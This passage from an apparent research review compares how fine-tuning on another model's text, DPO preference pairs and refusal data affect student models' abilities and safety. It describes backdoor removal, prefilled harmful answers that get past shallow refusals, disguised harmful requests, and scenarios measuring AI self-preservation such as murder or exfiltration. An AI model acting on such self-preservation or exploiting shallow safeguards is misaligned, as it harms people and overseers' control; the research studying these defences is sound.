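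How much harm a teacher's text does also depends on how developers train on it. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, found that a smaller learning rate, which makes each update to the weights smaller, could substantially reduce the loss of general capabilities from fine-tuning on a specialised subject. A comparison between teachers is therefore only informative if researchers hold such settings fixed or tune them for each teacher.

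### How much of the loss is reversible

If the student still has its old ability but uses it less often, repeated attempts should reveal it. Prasanna and colleagues gave a damaged Qwen3-30B up to 64 attempts at each Olympiad problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The gap between the damaged model and the original narrowed with more attempts but didn't close. Some of that narrowing would happen with any two models, because the better one has fewer problems left to solve.

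Reinforcement learning on Olympiad problems also helped often, but not consistently, even though it rewards whatever style leads to right answers. In this study, a few of the student's own chat answers were a more dependable remedy, though the researchers suspect that reinforcement learning with better settings would recover more.

Llama 3.3 70B is the clearest exception. When the researchers updated all of its weights instead of using LoRA, with Llama 3.1 8B as the teacher, the tags no longer separated the two modes and the model was worse in both. Training on its own earlier answers only partly restored its performance, while the Qwen students recovered fully. The researchers suggest that the 70B model may be poor at distinguishing the 8B model's text from its own, though they say they don't know why this would matter only with full-weight training. Some off-model training might therefore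 do lasting damage that the style account doesn't cover.

Xu, Prasanna and Westover (2026), in *How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT*, tested how many of the student's own answers recovery takes. They were trying to remove backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model shows only when a trigger appears in its prompt. They gave Qwen3-30B fifteen different backdoors, one at a time, and tried to train each out with Llama 3.1 8B's answers to ordinary prompts without the trigger. This weakened the student's mathematical ability. They then trained it on answers that the backdoored model had written to ordinary prompts, a step they call reminder training. The best balance between restoring mathematical ability and removing the backdoor came after 10 training steps, or 320 examples.

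In most cases the backdoor didn't come back much. The researchers selected checkpoints partly by how often the backdoor appeared, which a developer who doesn't know the trigger couldn't do, but they thought the effect was large enough to hold despite this. They were more worried that a misaligned model might pass its bad behaviour back through its own harmless-looking answers, as work on subliminal learning suggests it could.

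The tag method from the mode A and mode B experiment was also tested. Half of the data was the teacher's answers, and the other half was the student's own answers with a special tag in the prompt. This removed backdoors less effectively than plain off-model training. A split that preserves the student's mathematical ability in one context may also preserve its unwanted habits there.

### Cancelling the teacher's style

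Oliver Daniels, a doctoral student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, suggested in the discussion of off-model training that training on pairs of answers might avoid the problem altogether. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the student on two answers to the same prompt, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. If the same teacher wrote both, they share its phrasing and layout, so the difference between them might be mostly the behaviour that the developers want.

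Another participant tried DPO with answers from Llama 3.1 8B, marking the pirate version as preferred and the normal version as rejected. The student, Qwen3-30B, mostly didn't learn to talk like a pirate. Weakening the DPO setting that keeps the student close to its starting point produced some pirate speech, but not consistently. It also damaged the model's chat answers and, to a lesser degree, its mathematics.

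Daniels then used a system prompt to get the pirate answers from the model, and the same student failed in the same way. He next switched to the much larger Qwen3-235B and added a line to every prompt asking for an answer in the role of a fictional character. After training, this model talked like a pirate on about 60% of new prompts. He suggested that DPO works only if the student represents the difference within each pair as the intended behaviour, and if that behaviour is already close enough to what the student does.

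The second condition follows from how DPO scores its pairs. Its loss is low once the preferred answer has become likely enough relative to the rejected one, compared with where the two started. An answer whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion has made a large relative gain, but the model will still almost never produce it. SFT doesn't have this weakness, because its loss stays high until the answer itself is likely.

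Daniels changed the prompt and the model together, so his success doesn't show which change mattered, though the other participant doubted that model size was the reason. The extra line in the prompt also invites role play, so 60% is a generous estimate of how well the behaviour had become a default. Daniels became less enthusiastic about contrastive training, but he still gave it about a 40% chance of beating ordinary SFT by a wide margin in one use, getting full effort from a model that deliberately underperforms. These are informal experiments in a comment thread, but they show that removing the teacher's style from the training signal doesn't ensure that the student learns the behaviour.

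### Whether the behaviour comes with the style

Prasanna and colleagues measured what student models lose when fine-tuned on generic chat answers. They didn't add a safety behaviour to the teacher's text and test whether the students learned it, so their results don't show whether a student that got worse at mathematics also learned the teacher's caution.

De la Fuente and Conmy ran an experiment much closer to that question. They took GPT-4.1 responses that expressed either concern for animal welfare or a wish to keep operating, and had either GPT-4.1 or the student, Qwen3.5-4B, rewrite them to make the reasons more explicit. They trained one copy of the student on each version. They scored concern for animal welfare from 0 to 5 on 200 new prompts. For self-preservation, they used 36 scenarios in which another model talked to the student for up to eight turns, so the student had to sustain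 the behaviour in replies that built on its earlier ones.

Both traits were stronger after training on GPT-4.1's rewrites, but scores on science questions fell. The untrained student scored 73% to 74% on GPQA, compared with 67% to 69% for students trained on their own rewrites and 57% to 60% for students trained on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5. Rewrites by a larger Qwen model did as little damage as the student's own. MMLU scores showed no clear difference between the outside rewrites and the student's own, which agrees with the earlier finding that tests with short answers miss most of the damage.

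In this case, training on the outside rewriter's text gave the student both the style and the behaviour, and more of the behaviour than training on the student's own version did. But a 4-billion-parameter model may write a weaker argument for animal welfare than GPT-4.1 does, in which case the training texts differed in the strength of their arguments as well as in who wrote them. GPT-4.1 also graded the welfare answers, and it may have scored wording like its own more highly.

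De la Fuente and Conmy's other main experiment used a behaviour that developers might want. An earlier project had trained Qwen3-32B on reasoning and answers from Claude Opus that applied a philosophy of impermanence, meant to make a model less inclined to protect itself. De la Fuente and Conmy compared several ways of training. For each, they measured how often the model committed murder or exfiltration in scenarios that probe self-interested misbehaviour, and averaged the two rates.

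| Training of Qwen3-32B | GPQA Diamond | Misbehaviour in scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | about 40–46% |
| Claude's answers | 48.0% | about 2–3% |
| Qwen's own answers following the same philosophy | 60.6% | 12.1% |
| Claude's answers mixed with Qwen's generic answers | 68.7% | 4.0% |
| Claude's answers first, Qwen's generic answers afterwards | 71.2% | 41.0% |

The researchers didn't measure every row in the same session, and rates can shift by several points between sessions, but the large differences are much bigger than that. Training on Claude's text almost eliminated the misbehaviour and lowered science accuracy by about 22 points. Training on Qwen's own text reduced the misbehaviour less but still lowered accuracy by about 9 points, so authorship doesn't explain all of the loss.

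Part of the lost accuracy came from unfinished answers. In a version of the experiment that updated all the weights, the model trained only on Claude's text gave a final answer to about 71% of the questions, compared with 98% for the original model. Allowing longer answers didn't help, because the model either answered early or never did. It also made more mistakes on the questions it finished, so its reasoning had suffered too.

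Mixing in answers to unrelated prompts from the student model, Qwen, recovered most of the accuracy and kept the behaviour. These answers made up 23% of the examples, and results were similar over three training runs. Accuracy didn't recover when Claude Sonnet answered the same prompts. The added examples had to come from the student, as the style account predicts.

The order of training mattered as much as which model wrote the text. Adding Qwen's generic answers only after the training on Claude's text fully restored accuracy, but the misbehaviour also returned to about its original rate. This seems to conflict with the backdoor experiments, where a late reminder restored mathematics performance and the removed behaviour mostly stayed absent. However, that reminder worked best at 320 examples, and it had to preserve the absence of a triggered behaviour rather than a new disposition. The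 student and teacher models also differed, and neither experiment separates these factors. A developer who uses late on-model training to repair a student's reasoning would need to retest the safety behaviour afterwards.

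## Safety preference pairs in which a stronger model wrote the preferred answer

The same author wrote both answers in each of Daniels's DPO pairs. Many preference datasets instead take the preferred answer from a stronger model and the rejected one from the student, so the answers differ in authorship as well as quality. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that students trained for safety on such pairs complied with far more harmful requests than students trained on pairs of their own answers.

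### The DPO loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) presented the method as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first train a separate model to score answers. In DPO, the student's own probabilities provide the score. Let π_θ be the student and π_ref a frozen copy of it from before training. For a prompt x and an answer y, the implicit reward is

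r_θ(x, y) = β log [π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

If y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one, the loss is

L(θ) = −E[log σ(r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l))], where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

The constant β, often 0.1, sets how much a change in log-probability counts. Both rewards start at zero, so the loss starts at log 2, or about 0.69. The loss depends only on the *margin*, the difference between the two rewards. The margin grows if the preferred answer becomes more likely or the rejected one less likely. It also grows if both become less likely and the rejected one falls faster. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports that both probabilities can fall together, which moves probability to answers that aren't in the data.

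The loss has no term for safety. If both answers have 200 tokens, and training raises the log-probability of each preferred token by 0.125 nats and lowers that of each rejected token by the same amount, the two log-ratios differ by 50 nats. The margin is then 5 and the loss is below 0.01. The student could reach this loss through a slight general preference for the stronger model's phrasing, without learning which requests are harmful.

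Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, analyse a simplified student whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of an answer's features. Core features determine which answer is better, and the rest are spurious. The gradient at the start of training is −(β/2)·E[Δφ], where Δφ is the preferred answer's features minus the rejected answer's. The first update therefore increases each feature's weight in proportion to how much more common it is in preferred answers, whether it is core or spurious. A spurious feature can also gain weight because it is correlated with a core one. More pairs from the same source don't help with either problem, because both come from the source.

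With one fixed writer on each side, the size of the problem is easy to calculate. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, consider a feature such as the use of bullet points, which appears in a share p_w of the preferred writer's answers and p_l of the other writer's. Someone who looked only at that feature, and guessed when it didn't separate the two answers, would identify the preferred one with accuracy

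½ + ½ |p_w − p_l|.

If a stronger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the student in 20%, a model can identify the preferred answer 80% of the time from bullet points alone. Real pairs of writers differ in many such features, and a model can combine them.

### Attack success by source of the pairs

Wang and colleagues trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They trained each model with SFT on a mixture of general and safety data, then with DPO on preference pairs. The sets of pairs all used the same 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and differed only in the source of the answers.

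In three of the datasets, the rejected answer was a sample from the student. The preferred answer came from GPT-4o, from a larger open model, or from the original dataset, whose "human-chosen" answers were selected by people but written by models based on Alpaca. In three others, a *reward model*, which scores answers, picked the best and worst from a set written by the student alone, by six models of the student's size, or by all eleven models in the study. The seventh dataset kept the original pairs, in which people had labelled both answers.

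The researchers tested each student on 100 requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The last column below shows the average of the published rates for all six students.

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Qwen2.5-7B | Mean of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
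| Human-chosen | Student's | 64% | 56% | 68% | 57% |
| GPT-4o's | Student's | 56% | 52% | 66% | 54% |
| Larger model's | Student's | 50% | 62% | 68% | 55% |
| Human-chosen | Human-rejected | 27% | 25% | 41% | 26% |
| Best from six models | Worst from six models | 26% | 17% | 40% | 28% |
| Best from eleven models | Worst from eleven models | 30% | 5% | 39% | 22% |
| Student's best | Student's worst | 16% | 3% | 29% | 14% |

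With 100 requests, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the order of the first three rows could easily be due to chance. The last row differs from them by far more than that. Pairs built from a different set of safety prompts gave a similar overall result.

General ability seemed to depend much less on the source. When Wang and colleagues built pairs in the same ways from general prompts, average scores over five tests were 56–58% for Llama-3.1-8B, 50–51% for Mistral-7B-v0.3, and 63% for Qwen2.5-7B. Mistral-7B-v0.3 scored 37% on MMLU after training on GPT-4o's answers paired with its own, compared with 47% after training on the original pairs, but a higher score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, kept its average about the same. None of the five tests requires a long answer, so they could have missed damage to reasoning.

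### The evidence for a shortcut

Wang and colleagues conclude that the students learned to tell which model wrote an answer, not to be safe. Their first piece of evidence is the training loss, which fell to near zero within the first few steps when GPT-4o's answers were preferred over the student's own. When the student wrote both answers, the loss fell slowly and stayed fairly high.

Wang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features of a text, to distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones. It separated GPT-4o's answers from the student's almost perfectly, but its scores for the student's own best and worst answers overlapped considerably. Across the six students and seven datasets, attack success was high where the two sets of answers were easiest to tell apart, lowest where they were moderately easy to tell apart, and higher again where they were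 hard to tell apart. Wang and colleagues suggest that in the hardest cases the pairs contained too little information about safety.

Being able to tell the preferred and rejected answers apart is a useful warning, but it doesn't show what distinguishes them. A refusal is also easy to tell apart from instructions for making a weapon, and a student should learn that difference. One check would be to train the classifier on answers to harmless prompts, where it could learn only who wrote each one, and then apply it to the safety pairs. If it picked out the preferred answers, authorship would be enough to explain the separation.

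Curci and colleagues came closer to isolating style by giving their classifier only formatting features, such as bold text and hash marks. On answers to school mathematics problems, it ranked a random preferred answer above a random rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% for another, where guessing would give 50%. This shows that a usable shortcut can exist, at least in mathematics, but not that a student's behaviour depends on it.

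Wang and colleagues tried to find the shortcut by removing likely candidates from the pairs of human-chosen and student answers. The attack success rate was 51% at the start, 49% after they matched the average length of the two sets, 60% after they removed leftover formatting such as speaker labels, and 53% after they kept only pairs in which both answers were equally relevant to the prompt. All of these changes are within sampling error. The student may have used some other feature or a combination of features, but the results are also consistent with style not being the main problem.

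### Pairs that nobody checked

The three worst of the seven datasets were also the only ones in which no person or reward model had judged which answer in each pair was better. The student had already received some safety training, so some of its sampled answers were probably refusals. DPO would then lower the probability of those refusals, even when the stronger model's answer was no safer.

The most informative comparison is between the two kinds of pair with human-chosen answers. Replacing the human-rejected answer with a sample from the student raised the mean attack success rate from 26% to 57%. The preferred answers came from the same source in both cases, so the increase can't be explained by the fact that someone other than the student wrote them. Either the student learned a shortcut from the mismatch between the writers of the preferred and rejected answers, or many of the new rejected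 answers didn't deserve rejection. Wang and colleagues describe versions of the GPT-4o and larger-model datasets in which a reward model checks the answers. Results for those versions could help to decide between the two explanations, but the paper's full table of safety results doesn't include them.

Curci and colleagues' experiments on general tasks suggest that checking which answer is better matters considerably. They compared fixed pairs, in which a larger model's answer was always preferred to a smaller model's, with pairs drawn from many models and ranked by a judge. Averaged over four benchmarks, the judged pairs improved a 1-billion-parameter model by 4.8 points, while the fixed pairs barely changed its score. To test the effect of variety alone, they drew answers from nine models without using a judge. Three of the four models they trained did better on average than with fixed pairs,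 but by no more than about 1.2 points, and the results remained well below those from the judged data.

The fairest comparison is between the three datasets that used a reward model. The student's own answers gave the lowest attack success rate for all six students, with a mean of 14%, compared with 28% when the answers came from six models and 22% when they came from eleven. This supports the claim that the student's own text helps, but the advantage is much smaller than the roughly 40-point gap between the student's own answers and the unchecked pairs.

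This smaller advantage also depends on how successful attacks are counted. Wang and colleagues also report a measure that counts an answer as harmful unless it contains a stock refusal phrase. On that measure, the students trained on answers from all eleven models did best or tied for best in every case. For Mistral-7B-v0.3, the attack success rate was 12% after training on the eleven-model pairs and 68% after training on its own. GPT-4o's ratings are probably more accurate, because students trained on their own answers often refuse in unusual words. In one published example, the student replies that the instruction "is not appropriate for this platform". But the disagreement between the two measures suggests that students trained on the larger pool partly learned how other models phrase refusals.

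GPT-4o may favour answers that resemble its own, but this would make students trained on its text look safer, so it can't explain their poor results. The lack of pre-DPO results in the safety table is a bigger problem, because without them the table doesn't show whether the unchecked pairs made the students less safe or just failed to improve them.

### Other results on safety pairs

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found a smaller difference in the closest later test, reported in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*. They also used 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, and compared the dataset's own pairs with pairs chosen from 50 of the student's answers to each prompt, which one model scored for helpfulness and another for harm. They counted an AdvBench answer as harmful if it scored at least 3 out of 5, so their rates aren't directly comparable with Wang and colleagues'.

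| Student | Dataset pairs | Student's own pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.06% | 0.19% |
| Alpaca-7B | 66.3% | 58.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | 7.6% | 3.5% |

All three students became much less safe after further fine-tuning on harmless instructions, though those trained on their own pairs stayed 2 to 4 points safer. Alpaca-7B gained the most immediately after DPO. But Zhang and colleagues used dataset pairs that Alpaca-7B had generated, so authorship changed little or not at all for that student. Its gain more likely came from careful selection from 50 samples.

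The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) says that human-written refusals were improbable under its model, and that DPO on them made the model refuse too often and lose other abilities. Using refusals the model generated itself avoided both effects. Wang and colleagues' students instead complied too often, so training on outside text doesn't seem to push models consistently towards either refusing or complying.

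*Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) is a partial counterexample. Its training pairs consist of a preferred answer from a safer model and a rejected answer from the original model, much like the datasets that did worst for Wang and colleagues. DPO alone improved safety but made the text worse, while SFT on the safer model's answers followed by DPO produced safe, fluent answers. The preferred answers came from a model chosen for its safety, which may have made the labels more reliable.

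Pairs written by the student aren't sufficient either. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes an attempt to train a Brazilian model of 1.7 billion parameters on its own refusals, paired with its own harmful answers. Its accuracy on the training pairs was close to 100%, yet it refused none of 16 new harmful requests. The reward on the preferred answers rose to 0.85 with β at 0.1, which means that a typical refusal became about 5,000 times more likely. That evidently wasn't enough to overcome the model's strong tendency to comply. Daniels found the same weakness with pirate speech, and this result shows that a large margin can be misleading even when the same model wrote both answers.

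### Revising the student's answer as little as possible

If irrelevant differences within pairs cause the trouble, a stronger model could still write the preferred answer by revising the student's. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) call this method CLAIR in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. The student answers a prompt, and a stronger model revises the answer to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging while changing as little as possible. In one example, the student miscounts the Paris restaurants in a table, and the revision corrects the count but keeps the outline.

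The researchers tested CLAIR on 32,000 general prompts, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the student and GPT-4-turbo as the reviser. For comparison, GPT-4-turbo answered the same prompts without seeing the student's answers. In two other datasets, GPT-4-turbo served only as a judge, choosing between two of the student's answers in one and between other models' answers in the other. The researchers also tried a new loss, APO-zero, defined as −σ(r_θ(x, y_w)) + σ(r_θ(x, y_l)). It separately raises the preferred answer's reward and lowers the rejected answer's, whereas DPO constrains only the difference between the two.

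The table gives the change in score on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, averaged over 18 checkpoints.

| Pairs | DPO, June version | DPO, August version | APO-zero, June version | APO-zero, August version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's answer and its revision | −1.7 | +2.8 | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Student's answer and a fresh GPT-4-turbo answer | −6.9 | −4.4 | −2.7 | −12.0 |
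| Two student answers, judged | +0.6 | +2.7 | 0.0 | +2.2 |
| Two answers from other models, judged | −0.7 | +2.9 | −2.0 | +1.3 |

GPT-4-turbo wrote the preferred answers in the first two rows, so the difference between the rows comes from whether it started from the student's text. Ordinary SFT on its fresh answers raised the student's scores by 0.5 and 2.7 points, and they did harm only when the loss contrasted them with the student's answers. This is better evidence than the safety experiments provide that the contrast itself can do harm, because the preferred answers stayed the same and only the training method changed.

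Revision has a less clear advantage over judged pairs. With DPO, the revised pairs did no better than pairs of judged student answers, and they did better only with APO-zero. The paper's headline gain of 7.65 points is from the best of 18 checkpoints on the June version, whereas the average is 2.9. The revisions also weren't very small. A revised answer shared 43% of its distinct tokens with the original, compared with 39% for two separate student answers and 24% for a student answer and a fresh one from GPT-4-turbo.

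The training curves for revised and fresh answers looked very similar, even though the results were very different. A rapidly falling loss is therefore weak evidence that the student is learning a harmful shortcut, because learning differences that matter can also lower the loss quickly.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues didn't test safety. They mention earlier work in which a model revised its answers according to written principles to make them safer, but that work didn't aim to keep the changes small. Minimal revision would suit an answer that is harmful in one detail, such as medical advice with a dangerous dose. It is harder to apply when the student has complied fully with a harmful request, because a refusal would replace nearly all of the text. The student's own samples can't always supply the preferred answer, and Zhang and colleagues had to discard any prompt for which none of the 50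 samples was safe enough. A stronger model's revision could provide a safe answer for those prompts.

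## Refusals written for a model and refusals it writes itself

When a student fully complies with a harmful request, developers usually replace its whole answer with a refusal, a practice called *refusal rewriting*. The student then trains on the request followed directly by the refusal. Most refusals open with one of a few stock phrases. A student that has learned only to open with these phrases will still refuse in ordinary use, but it may behave quite differently once an answer has started in some other way.

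### Safety training in the first few tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that safety training had mainly changed how answers begin. They compared chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the base models, which had no safety training, on 330 harmful requests. Llama's chat model opened 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

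The researchers then started the base models' answers with phrases like these and let the models continue. On its own, the Llama base model answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully, as judged by GPT-4. When its answers began with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For Gemma, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Pretraining text contains many refusals, and a base model given the start of one continues it the way refusals usually continue. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe by changing only the first few words of its answers.

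To see whether it had, Qi and colleagues took a harmful answer y to each request x, written by a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo that no longer refused. At each position k they computed

D_KL(π_chat(· | x, y_<k) ‖ π_base(· | x, y_<k)), where D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) log [P(v)/Q(v)]

and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the two models predict the next token identically. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted its continuation much as the base model did.

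The probability of a harmful answer h to a prompt x is π(h₁ | x) × π(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁). If training pushes the first factor close to zero, the product is also close to zero, even when the second factor is 1. The model then almost never starts the harmful answer itself, but it would finish one that had already been started.

More context leaves fewer plausible next words, so two language models probably agree more as an answer goes on anyway. This makes the divergence curve weak evidence by itself. A test that supplies the start of a harmful answer is more convincing. Llama's chat model gave almost no harmful answers when given only the request. When also given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time, and with the first 40 tokens, 57.0% of the time.

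A fine-tuning experiment provides similar evidence. Training the Llama chat model on the harmless task of summarising dialogues raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. The rate rose only to 3.2% when training included a penalty that mainly kept the first five tokens' probabilities close to the original model's.

### Examples that return to a refusal

Ordinary refusal data has the same gap as the data in the driving example, because it contains no cases in which a harmful answer has already begun. People who write training examples have no reason to start helping with a crime and then stop. Qi and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning on the model's own answers doesn't fill the gap either. Once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it rarely begins a harmful answer, so the reward can't penalise how it would continue one.

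Their remedy was to train on *safety recovery examples*, each with a request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and a refusal r. The loss is

−log π_θ(r | x, h_≤k),

which covers only the refusal, so the student doesn't learn to write the harmful opening. In half of the draws k was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and in the rest it was a random number from 1 to 100. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 such examples, along with its own earlier answers to harmless requests.

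After this training, the model produced a harmful continuation in 4.5% of cases when given 40 tokens of a harmful answer, down from 57.0%. Its divergence from the base model also rose at later token positions. In a general comparison with an older OpenAI model, its win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

Those tests closely resemble the training data. Better evidence of transfer comes from a test in which the researchers changed only the sampling settings and the model wrote its whole answer itself. Harmful answers fell from 54.9% to 11.3% on the same 330 requests. Some of that improvement may come from the ordinary refusals in the training mixture, but at least part of the behaviour evidently carried over to answers the model wrote entirely itself.

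### Later evidence on depth

Llama 2 and the first Gemma are now old, and the harmful answers in the 2024 measurement came from a different model. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) made a related measurement on text the student had written itself, in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*. They sampled answers to 500 harmful requests from Qwen3-0.6B and, at each token, compared its predictions with those of the same model under a safety instruction. The divergence peaked within the first 10 tokens, faded after about 30, and was concentrated on particular tokens, such as "Sure" and the marks that begin a heading. This measures the effect of an instruction rather than of safety training, but it suggests that the choice to comply or refuse still comes early in newer models' answers.

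Shallow refusals are an avoidable result of training on preference pairs. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary DPO with a version that trains in stages, and measures how strongly each suppresses the tokens of unsafe answers. Between token positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 with ordinary DPO and 9.0 with the staged version.

There is also evidence that models often contain the information needed for a late refusal. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's activations distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly as the answer gets longer. The signal is strong at the special tokens that open the assistant's turn, when researchers insert them partway through the answer, but weak at the answer's ordinary tokens. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that training should connect this recognition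 of harm to recovery at any point in the answer, which is roughly what the recovery examples tried to do.

Some researchers have traced refusals to a small part of the network. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites work attributing safety behaviour in Llama models to 50 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cautions that such findings come from selected models and settings and don't establish that training after pretraining changes only style.

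### Fresh refusals and stale ones

If a student can learn little more than an opening phrase, it may matter who wrote it. Irpan and colleagues collected harmful requests that the student refused when they were stated plainly but answered when extra text disguised them. They compared consistency training, which used the student's own refusals of the plain requests, with "SFT on stale data", which used refusals from the previous generation of the same model family. Gemma 3 models learned from Gemma 2's refusals, and Gemini 2.5 Flash learned from Gemini 2.0 Flash's.

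The table shows how often each model answered disguised harmful requests from two test sets, and how often it answered harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Student | Refusals | Harmful answered, ClearHarm | Harmful answered, WildguardTest | Harmless answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | No training | 88.8% | 51.4% | 98.1% |
| | Stale | 3.9% | 18.7% | 81.9% |
| | Fresh | 33.7% | 20.3% | 92.4% |
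| Gemma 3 27B | No training | 76.4% | 55.5% | 97.1% |
| | Stale | 6.1% | 17.4% | 69.9% |
| | Fresh | 11.0% | 18.4% | 89.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No training | 67.8% | 47.2% | 98.1% |
| | Stale | 11.2% | 13.9% | 87.5% |
| | Fresh | 2.9% | 8.4% | 73.1% |

Both Gemma students refused more requests, harmful and harmless alike, when trained on the stale refusals, while the Gemini student did so when trained on the fresh ones. The source of the refusals therefore seems to have mostly changed how much the student refused, with little consistent effect on how well it told harmful requests from harmless ones. Gemma 3 27B is the best case for fresh refusals, since with them it answered far more harmless requests and was only slightly less safe. However, the harmless test has only 105 prompts, and the researchers chose each model's training settings by a combined score, so the chosen settings can differ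 in how they balance refusing harmless requests against answering harmful ones.

Models trained on fresh refusals scored 0.5 to 1.6 points higher on MMLU, a test of general ability, than those trained on stale ones. The gap was much larger for Gemini 2.5 Flash in the sycophancy experiment. Its MMLU score fell from 90.3% to 66.4% after training on GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers, but only to 89.1% after training on its own. It resisted a user's wrong suggestion 86.0% of the time before training, 81.4% after training on GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers and 89.2% after training on its own.

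Irpan and colleagues suggest that Gemini 2.0 Flash was too recent to do the kind of damage GPT-3.5-Turbo did. The content of the text may matter too, because an old model's answer to a science question can contain bad reasoning, while its refusal contains hardly any reasoning to imitate.

They also tried *activation consistency training*, which uses no answers. It pushes the model's internal activations on a disguised request toward those on the plain request, and its loss covers only prompt tokens. On Gemma 2 27B this cut harmful answers on ClearHarm from 71.3% to 13.5%, while the model answered about as many harmless requests as before. The student can't have learned an opening phrase from refusals in the training text, because there were none. The method was much less effective on newer models, and reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate only to 52.2%.

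### Safety examples sampled from the aligned model

Developers also use refusals to protect a model's safety while they fine-tune it for something else. Original safety data would suit this purpose, but few companies release it. *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) replaces it with examples the model generates itself. The model writes requests on 38 safety topics and then answers them. A separate classifier flags the unsafe answers, and the model redoes those by context distillation, answering the same requests with an added instruction to refuse.

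Fang and colleagues mixed one part of this data with nine parts of ordinary task data, such as mathematics or medical questions. They compared it with Aegis and BeaverTails, two publicly available safety datasets, after removing answers labelled unsafe. The table gives the share of harmful answers, averaged over five tasks.

| Safety data in the mixture | OLMo 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
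| None | 0.95% | 6.28% | 16.41% | 45.54% |
| Aegis | 2.53% | 3.62% | 11.78% | 12.81% |
| BeaverTails | 14.01% | 31.60% | 42.21% | 43.42% |
| The model's own, with unsafe answers rewritten | 0.50% | 0.58% | 10.70% | 13.68% |

Of these models, only OLMo 2 has public original safety data, which gave 0.60%, about the same as the model's own examples. BeaverTails made three of the four models much less safe. Unfamiliar wording alone is unlikely to explain this, and Fang and colleagues blame noisy examples. Aegis, which also came from outside, helped every model except OLMo 2, though its small lead on Mistral is within the variation between runs.

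A more revealing comparison uses text that Llama 3 wrote in all three cases. When its answers were left unchanged, the harmful rate was 5.91%, hardly better than with no safety data. Deleting the unsafe answers lowered the rate to 4.99%, and rewriting them as refusals lowered it to 0.58%. Nearly all of the benefit came from correcting the unsafe answers, while Llama 3's safe answers to easier requests did no better than Aegis.

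Fang and colleagues didn't measure refusals of harmless requests, so some of this improvement could come from the model refusing more requests of all kinds. They also found that when they increased the share of safety data from 10% to 30% alongside school mathematics problems, Llama 3's rate of harmful answers on one test rose from 0.86% to 8.07%.

### Reasoning models that write their own safety reasoning

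When a model reasons at length before answering, rewriting its refusals means replacing much more text. A fixed refusal can skip the reasoning, and a stronger model can supply its own reasoning, but both move the student away from how it normally reasons. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had each student write its own safety reasoning. They told it that a request was harmful and that it should refuse, sampled its reasoning and answer, and kept the samples that a safety classifier accepted. They then trained the student on these samples with the instruction removed, together with its own answers to harmless requests.

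The table compares this method with three earlier ones on two student models with 8 billion parameters each. DirectRefusal adds the same short piece of reasoning to every refusal. SafeChain and STAR-1 use reasoning written by a larger model. The reasoning score is the average score on four tests of mathematics and science.

| Training data | Qwen3: harmful answers | Qwen3: harmless refused | Qwen3: reasoning | R1-Distill: harmful answers | R1-Distill: harmless refused | R1-Distill: reasoning |
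|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 0.4% | 76.1% | 52.3% | 0.4% | 67.7% |
| DirectRefusal | 24.4% | 37.6% | 78.0% | 32.4% | 50.0% | 62.9% |
| SafeChain | 41.2% | 1.2% | 78.7% | 44.5% | 1.6% | 64.1% |
| STAR-1 | 24.4% | 6.8% | 78.6% | 21.3% | 12.0% | 64.5% |
| Student's own | 9.1% | 1.2% | 78.4% | 27.1% | 1.6% | 67.6% |

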